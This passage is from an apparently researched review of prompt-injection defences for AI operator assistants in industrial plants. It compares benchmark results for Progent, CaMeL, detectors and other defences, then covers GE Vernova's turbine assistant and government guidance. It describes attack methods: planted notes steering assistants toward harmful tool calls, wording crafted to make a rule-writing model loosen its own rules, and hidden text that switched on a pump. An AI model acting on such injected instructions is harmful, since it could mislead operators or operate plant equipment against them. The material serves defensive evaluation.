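|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks around untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeating the user's task | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Later training of the same kind | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
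| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Comparing two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

The team kept each defence's original test set-up, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. The StruQ attacks, for instance, only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, which is easier than making it carry out a harmful action. The attackers also had ample computing power and, for the detectors, could see the detector's confidence score. Someone who can only write into a plant's maintenance tickets would have neither advantage. The rates therefore describe what a well-equipped attacker can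 achieve, and a typical intruder would probably do worse.

All twelve defences depend on a model to recognise or resist the attack. The study did not include CaMeL, FIDES or other designs in which ordinary software decides what is allowed, and AIOpsShield has not been tested against an adaptive attacker either.

### How Progent checks a tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system of this second kind. It is a form of structured output validation in which the permitted values change with each request:

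1. An LLM reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules about which tools the assistant may call and with what inputs.
2. Ordinary software compares every call with the rules. It applies prohibitions first and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. When a tool returns a result, the LLM may propose new rules.
4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old ones.

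Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that rules *P* allow. The software adopts new rules *P*′ automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). A change that would allow any new call needs approval, whatever the LLM has read.

Suppose an operator asks for a summary of the alarms on pump 4. The initial rules would allow the assistant to read that pump's alarms and little else. If a planted note leads the assistant to try to stop pump 5, the rules don't allow the call. If the note also leads the LLM that writes the rules to expand them, the solver detects the expansion and refers it for approval.

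With GPT-4o in both roles, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of simulated assistants, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent had little effect on utility on either benchmark. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. They also tried three adaptive attacks, including attempts to make the LLM loosen its rules. These raised the attack success rate only slightly.

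No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would always refuse to add a malicious address. The result therefore mainly shows that a perfect reviewer is sufficient. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even with the best display. Progent would at least rarely ask for approval, since only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions.

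Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the user's permissions, such as steering an assistant towards one of several acceptable hotels. Shi and colleagues left two attack goals of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests. Progent also does not cover misleading text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that malicious tool results may lead the LLM to relax the rules. The solver would detect this, but that helps only if someone then refuses the change.

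### An independent repeat

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which both acted as the assistant and wrote the rules. They used eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo areas and ran everything three times. Their adapted attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get the LLM to write a rule allowing it.

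| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Attack success, average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |
| **Tasks completed under attack, average** | **45.2%** | **27.1%** | **25.8%** |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one on average, but Progent may not be the only reason. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the attack's milder wording, meant to win over the rule-writing model, also made the assistant less likely to obey. They tried only this one kind of adapted attack, on a weak model. The three runs gave similar results, but all used the same 24 tasks, so they do not show how Progent would do on others.

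The loss of utility is harder to dismiss. In office work, no attack succeeded even without a defence, yet Progent cut the share of completed tasks from 56.3% to 28.5%. It also needed about fifteen times as many LLM calls per task. A stronger model would probably write better rules, as GPT-4o did for Progent's designers. Narisetty and colleagues had some interest in a good result, because their employer builds security tools on the same principle, but they report these drawbacks plainly.

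### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo favours defences that restrict an assistant early on, because few of its tasks require the assistant to change its plan. Li and colleagues count only 6 out of 97. Their AgentDyn benchmark has 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks, all of which require a change of plan. Each task also contains a legitimate third-party instruction that the assistant must follow, such as a request to log in before paying, so a defence cannot succeed by ignoring every instruction in outside text.

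| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

Progent kept the attack success rate low but cut the number of completed tasks by at least half with every model. Li and colleagues found that the LLM struggled to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools. Its mistakes accumulated over a long task until the rules blocked almost everything useful. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models, so the absence of successful attacks is not evidence of security. CaMeL may have failed partly because of how it was set up, since it needs extensive policies written for each new environment. Ma and colleagues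 left it out of their own AgentDyn tests for that reason.

In their AgentDyn tests, Li and colleagues considered Meta SecAlign the most practical choice, with 55.0% of tasks completed and an attack success rate of 9.0%. But they used AgentDojo's fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken Meta SecAlign 96% of the time. A buyer who relied only on the AgentDyn results would have chosen a defence with a known weakness.

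### The same attacker against both kinds of defence

The comparison between these studies is uneven because the attacks on Progent were much weaker than those on the twelve earlier defences. AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues, comes closer to a fair comparison. It tests ten defences, some of which judge text and some of which restrict actions, against the same automated attacker. The attacker had information about the general types of defence but not about which one it faced. Its only feedback was how often each attempt worked, and it had six rounds to improve.

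With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a model that removes injected text. The rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which combines rules with an LLM that judges instructions. Against Progent, the adapted attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, no real improvement on the fixed attack.

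CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced utility the most on four of the five models. ROPE, a form of provenance tracking, balanced security and utility better. It blocks a call if a sensitive value came from untrusted content instead of the user, and it reduced utility on AgentDojo by at most seven percentage points. Several of AutoDojo's researchers also designed ROPE, so an outside team should try to reproduce that result.

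These figures probably understate what an attacker could achieve against Progent and DRIFT, because Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against a different configuration from the one they tested. To save money, they used another LLM to write the rules during development, then switched to GPT-4o for the measurements.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was less precise. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 43.3% of the time when the request named the action and every detail. The rate was 63.9% when the assistant had to find a detail elsewhere, such as the amount of a bill, and 87.5% when the request left the action itself to outside text. The last group contains only four tasks, but the difference is plausible, because an attacker's addition to a document looks like part of the task when the user has asked the assistant to do whatever the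 document requires. PIGuard, which looks for text that reads like an instruction, let through 17.3% of the adapted attacks when the request was complete and 54.2% when it left the action to outside text.

*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) used more realistic tasks, turning three existing benchmarks of ordinary work into injection tests and giving the attacker up to twelve rounds. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the assistant, none of the eight defences was both secure and useful. On AppWorld, which simulates personal apps, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 50.0% to 25.0% with little loss of utility. CaMeL cut it to zero, but scored 33.7% on the ordinary tasks, compared with 82.5% for the undefended assistant. On command-line tasks with CaMeL, the attack success rate and the task score were both zero. Some of the planted text may also never have reached CaMeL because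 of how the test delivered the attacks.

Attacks on DRIFT succeeded 22.9% of the time on AppWorld, a far higher rate than on AgentDojo. The scoring may exaggerate the difference, because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the assistant requested the harmful call, even if the defence then blocked it. They did not test Progent.

### Repeated attempts on newer models

Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. When the model was used as a coding assistant, adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred.

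If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate rose more slowly, which suggests that some situations remained difficult to attack however often the attacker tried, while in others the attacker succeeded early. Repeated attempts still made the attacker about thirteen times as likely to succeed.

Later models do better on some tests but are still not safe. Wang and colleagues also ran their AppWorld attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. All three resisted the attacks better than the other models tested, but attacks still succeeded against each more than 20% of the time. The study did not include the largest current models, which may do better. Its rates are not comparable with those for Opus 4.5 because the tasks and attackers differ.

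A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Nguyen and colleagues ran fixed attacks on 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found attack success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%. Models with higher scores on a broad test of knowledge resisted only slightly better.

### Whether checks outside the model are harder to beat

Narisetty and colleagues argue that deterministic checks differ from detectors as targets because an attacker can reword a message until a detector accepts it, but rewording does not change whether a rule permits a payment to a particular account. The AutoDojo results support this argument, since the same attacker gained a lot against the detectors and almost nothing against Progent.

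The evidence is still limited. No published study has attacked Progent or CaMeL with anything like the computing power and human effort that Nasr and colleagues used. Narisetty and colleagues name the obvious next test, an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow.

A deterministic check can also fail because of its inputs. In Xia's simulated grid, the consequence check relied on data that the attacker controlled, so the attacker did not have to persuade a model. Moving a decision out of the model prevents clever wording from swaying it, but attackers can then target the rules, labels and measurements that the decision depends on.

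### From office tasks to control rooms

An attacker would usually find it harder to adapt to a control-room assistant than to an office assistant. Someone using an office assistant to steal money can see whether the payment arrived, but a changed recommendation on an operator's screen leaves no trace outside the building. A failed attempt may also alert the staff. If the plant used a commercial model and a published defence, the attacker could practise on a copy, but some attacks that worked on the copy would fail on the real system. When Nguyen and colleagues moved successful attacks to different software built around the same models, fewer than a quarter still worked.

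Progent's approach suits routine switching better than fault-finding. Its rules, like PACE's permissions, can restrict the assistant to a branch that the operator names. They can't do this when the operator only says to carry out a work order, the kind of request that proved most vulnerable in AutoDojo. Diagnosing a fault resembles the AgentDyn tasks, where Progent's rules blocked most of the useful work. A company could give an assistant broad permission to read during diagnosis and require a new, specific request before it changes anything.

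Even a precise rule does not account for the state of the grid, so a consequence check would still be necessary. Wang and colleagues also found that attacks that altered an action the user wanted, such as by changing the amount of a payment, worked more often than attacks that added a new action. The equivalent in a plant is an attack that puts the wrong branch number in a genuine switching job.

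These benchmarks provide almost no evidence about spoofed telemetry. Wang and colleagues deliberately exclude false statements that the owner of the data is entitled to make, such as a supplier's change to the amount on its own bill. A compromised pressure gauge is a similar case, since it is the legitimate source of the pressure reading. The office tests also mostly count harmful tool calls, so they would miss most misleading advice.

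## Deployed systems, demonstrations and official guidance

Some plants already use operator assistants, and government agencies have begun to advise on installing them. At two gas power plants, GE Vernova restricts its model to a few narrow jobs. A security designer might do the same, but the company did so for accuracy, speed and cost, and its account of the system includes no attack test. The agencies recommend versions of prompt isolation, structured output validation and provenance tracking, also without testing how well these measures resist attack.

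### Two designs that GE Vernova dropped

GE Vernova's assistant traces signals through a gas turbine controller's logic to find the cause of a trip, which is an automatic shutdown that the controller triggers when it detects a dangerous condition. An engineer doing this by hand starts from the signal that triggered the trip and works backwards. This can take hours in one controller that Fu and Gabriel describe in their November 2026 account, which has 28,189 logic blocks.

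In the first design, a model that can read images extracted the logic from a 6,979-page printout of the control diagrams. Only about half of the connections it reported matched real ones (precision 0.51). About 65% of the pages were not diagrams, and the model reported components on them that did not exist. It also lost connections between pages. The later stages did not recheck the connections, so the errors would have carried through to every answer.

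In an earlier trial on a sample of 100 pages, the model copied 75% of the logic equations exactly, compared with 36% on the full document. The team then asked the plant's controls engineers where the printout came from and learned that the engineering software could export the same information as a structured file. Loading that file took less than ten seconds, whereas the model had needed 3.1 hours on four high-end processors.

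The second design used the exported data but let an LLM plan its own tool calls to search it. Fu and Gabriel compared this with a version in which ordinary software ran a fixed search for each type of question. Both versions used the same model and data, and answered each of 40 questions three times.

| | LLM plans the search | Fixed searches |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score | 85% | 94% |
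| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Average tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Overlap of retrieved items between runs (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The planning LLM made from 0 to 31 database calls per question, so it sometimes answered without looking anything up. The correctness scores are less certain than the other figures because another LLM graded the answers. The questions also came from templates and concerned the logic around a single alarm. Fu and Gabriel therefore treat the scores as a comparison of the two designs, not as an estimate of accuracy in the field.

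### How the deployed assistant works

The assistant now in use answers a question in four steps:

1. Software looks for familiar phrases, such as "what drives", to identify the type of question. If it finds none, the LLM picks one of eight types or marks the question as unsupported, in which case the assistant declines to answer.
2. Software looks up the components named in the question. If a name fits several components, the assistant asks which one the engineer means. One block name appears in more than 150 places in the controller.
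3. Fixed code searches a graph of the control logic, within limits on the depth and size of the search.
4. The LLM explains the result in words. The engineer also sees the retrieved part of the graph, which the LLM cannot change.

GE Vernova rebuilds the graph from a new export whenever the plant's control configuration changes, and gives each graph a version number. The assistant can read the plant's alarms and stored measurements but cannot write to the control system.

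In the first step, the LLM can return only a category, which is a strict form of structured output validation. This step also resembles the action-selector design pattern for prompt isolation. Text in the graph reaches the LLM only in the last step, when that text can no longer trigger another search for the same question. The versioned export provides simple provenance tracking by linking each answer to a known revision of the control logic, but it does not label individual values or restrict how the assistant may use them.

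Site rules forbid sending plant data outside, so GE Vernova's model has to run on a single local server, and fixed searches keep its workload small and predictable. GE Vernova chose these restrictions for those reasons rather than to stop attackers. They would still limit an attacker, but the paper gives no attack success rate to show by how much.

Fixed operations also limit what engineers can ask. Fu and Gabriel recommend them when designers can list all the valid operations in advance, and consider LLM planning appropriate for open-ended work. All 40 test questions belonged to the eight supported types, so the test does not measure how often the assistant would have to reject a real question.

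### What could still mislead the engineer

The LLM's explanation can be wrong even when the graph is right. In the paper's worked example, the LLM describes signals such as TNK14HS2_SEL as tank level and pressure indicators. Turbine engineers conventionally use the number 14 for speed devices, so these are probably speed settings. An experienced engineer would notice, but no software in the system checks the wording. An attacker who could edit the descriptions in the control logic might cause similar errors, although someone with that access could do more damage directly.

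False measurements are a more realistic danger. The graph shows which conditions could have caused a trip, and recorded measurements then show which one did. Fu and Gabriel replayed a trip from October 2025 in which the commanded position of a compressor valve fell from 100 to 40 while its measured position stayed near 97. They concluded that the valve had not moved. If the valve had moved but a faulty or manipulated sensor had kept reporting 97, the records would look the same and the analysis would identify the wrong part as the cause.

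This replay is the paper's only example from the field. Fu and Gabriel did not measure whether the assistant shortened investigations or kept the plants running longer. Their account is good evidence that a plant can run a tightly restricted assistant on modest local hardware, but it provides no evidence that the assistant would withstand someone trying to mislead it.

The assistant cannot write to the control system, so a successful injection could not operate equipment directly. In 2025, *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, by the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet, showed that hidden text could make an assistant that did have write access switch on a pump in a mock industrial control system.

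### Government principles for industrial AI

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The principles are voluntary and cover several kinds of AI, including LLMs.

CISA and its partners ask companies to control who can view or change plant data, protect it from poisoning (deliberate corruption), and extend their data integrity programmes to AI systems. Much of this advice concerns the data used to train a model. The most useful advice on false readings during operation is in the part on staff training, which recommends teaching operators to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses. Xia's grid program read independent meters before every decision, whereas under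 the principles a trained person decides when a check is worth the time.

The agencies use "validation" in a broader sense than structured output validation. They want companies to test an AI system on separate equipment before connecting it to a live plant, then keep measuring its accuracy. They also want companies to set safe operating limits and return to conventional or manual control if performance falls below a threshold. These steps can catch a generally unreliable model, but they may miss a model with an excellent record that makes one dangerous recommendation after reading a tampered work order.

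The agencies' advice on human oversight depends on what the system can do. Recommendations from an advisory system should go through the plant's existing process for approving changes, so they get the same review as an engineer's proposal. They urge caution with systems that influence control directly, because a problem may escalate before anyone notices it. The agencies conclude that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

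To keep AI systems separate from control networks, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends selected data out and the AI system has no permanent connection back in. An intruder who took over the AI system would then have no ready route to the equipment. This is network isolation rather than prompt isolation, so a false reading or planted instruction can still reach the assistant with the genuine data and mislead it.

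The agencies expect companies to use LLMs mostly in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant. GE Vernova's assistant is already closer to the equipment, since it connects to the alarm server and the database of past measurements. The principles mention prompt injection only as an example of a risk and refer readers to general advice on secure development, integration and testing.

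### More specific advice on agents

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced more detailed guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, written jointly by six agencies, including Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC). The guidance is mainly about office and business computing but is also meant for companies that run critical infrastructure. It comes much closer to covering the three measures.

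| | Industrial principles, December 2025 | Guidance on agents, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt isolation | No specific advice | Set a clear order of priority for instructions, filter inputs, and separate agents that read from agents that act |
| Structured output validation | Set safe operating limits | Allow only approved tools, set limits the agent cannot override, and confirm critical outputs against several sources |
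| Provenance tracking | Log the AI system's inputs, outputs and identity | Consider how far to trust each source, and record what the agent retrieved |
| Consequence check | Test in simulation before deployment | Rate actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility |
| Human approval | Keep people involved in critical decisions | Require approval for high-impact actions, under rules the agent does not set |

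Neither document calls for checking the consequences of each action. Rating actions in advance is a poor substitute because it ignores the state of the equipment when the action is taken.

The guidance on trust also falls short of provenance tracking. Under the guidance, LLM agents should consider the trust level of their sources when making decisions. This leaves the judgement to the model that an attacker is trying to mislead, whereas FIDES and similar systems enforce trust rules in software outside the model. Recording what an agent retrieved helps only in a later investigation.

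The agencies recommend some measures that have done badly in tests, such as filters for injected prompts. Commercial detectors missed nearly all the attack text that Pasquini and colleagues, and Shah, placed in logs. The agencies describe input controls as only a partial remedy, however, and advise companies not to rely on any single defence. They also suggest having redundant agents check each other, but this will help little if the agents share a weakness or read the same false measurement.

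The firmest restriction in the guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that switches grid equipment. One reason the agencies give is that evaluation results can change with small differences in wording, and current methods only partly reflect real conditions. They believe these gaps make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

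A company that follows this guidance can show that it has adopted practices its regulators and peers are likely to accept. But the agencies base their recommendations on professional judgement and report no experiments, so one can infer little from compliance about how often an attack on a particular assistant would succeed.

### Standards still in preparation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on further guidance. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) outlines a plan for guidelines on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. In September, NIST released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). The announcement lists changes such as better network monitoring and coverage of more industries, but does not mention AI.

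NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) in November and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks on AI agents and the defences against them. Researchers now define a successful attack very differently, so a shared vocabulary would make their studies easier to compare, though a plant would need more than that to choose a defence.

### Incidents and what they involve

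Neither of the two joint guidance documents cites a confirmed case in which injected text or false telemetry misled a deployed operator assistant. The May guidance illustrates risks with invented scenarios, such as a compromised purchasing agent that approves payments. The weakness that Tenable's security researchers found in Google's cloud assistant affected a real product, but they did not report an attack on a plant.

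Official warnings about AI and industrial controllers mostly concern attackers who use AI as a tool, rather than the security of operator assistants. In August 2026, the NSA and four other US agencies warned of a campaign against Siemens controllers that used AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring software. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that the agencies thought the activity was probably preparation for later disruption. They did not name the attackers.

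CISA published a second warning, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), on 30 November. It had responded to numerous US intrusions, some at critical infrastructure organisations, in which LLM agents automated parts of the attack. CISA found that the agents made intrusions faster and more numerous but did not change the techniques used or the weaknesses exploited.

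In these cases, the LLM was the attacker's own tool, so they are not evidence that anyone misled an operator's assistant. They are still relevant to spoofed telemetry, because someone who controls a PLC can make it report false values. Brian Proctor, who heads an industrial security-testing company, told Greig that such campaigns could leave equipment in a condition that nobody in the control room can see. An assistant relying on the same controller's data would not detect it either.

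The number of recorded incidents is a poor measure of how well deployed assistants resist attack, because it also depends on how many attacks people attempt and what share of the successful ones someone recognises and reports. A low count could mean that the defences work, that few attackers have tried, or that successful attacks went unnoticed or unreported.

The last explanation is plausible in industry. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that after an industrial incident, too many organisations cannot establish what happened, when or why. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial security monitoring, and so has a commercial interest in making this claim. But GE Vernova's deployment has a related gap. Site rules prevent the plants from sending usage data to a central service, so the company cannot search that data for signs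 of manipulation across its installations.

Reporting practices are also new. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the NSA published in October for handling and reporting incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses "SI" for "super intelligence", still lists evidence collection and information sharing as future work.

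To establish that false telemetry misled an assistant, an investigator would need to know what the assistant read, what it answered and what the equipment was actually doing. The logs that the government principles recommend would supply the first two. The investigator could learn the third only if the plant had also kept a reading from an instrument that the attacker did not control.
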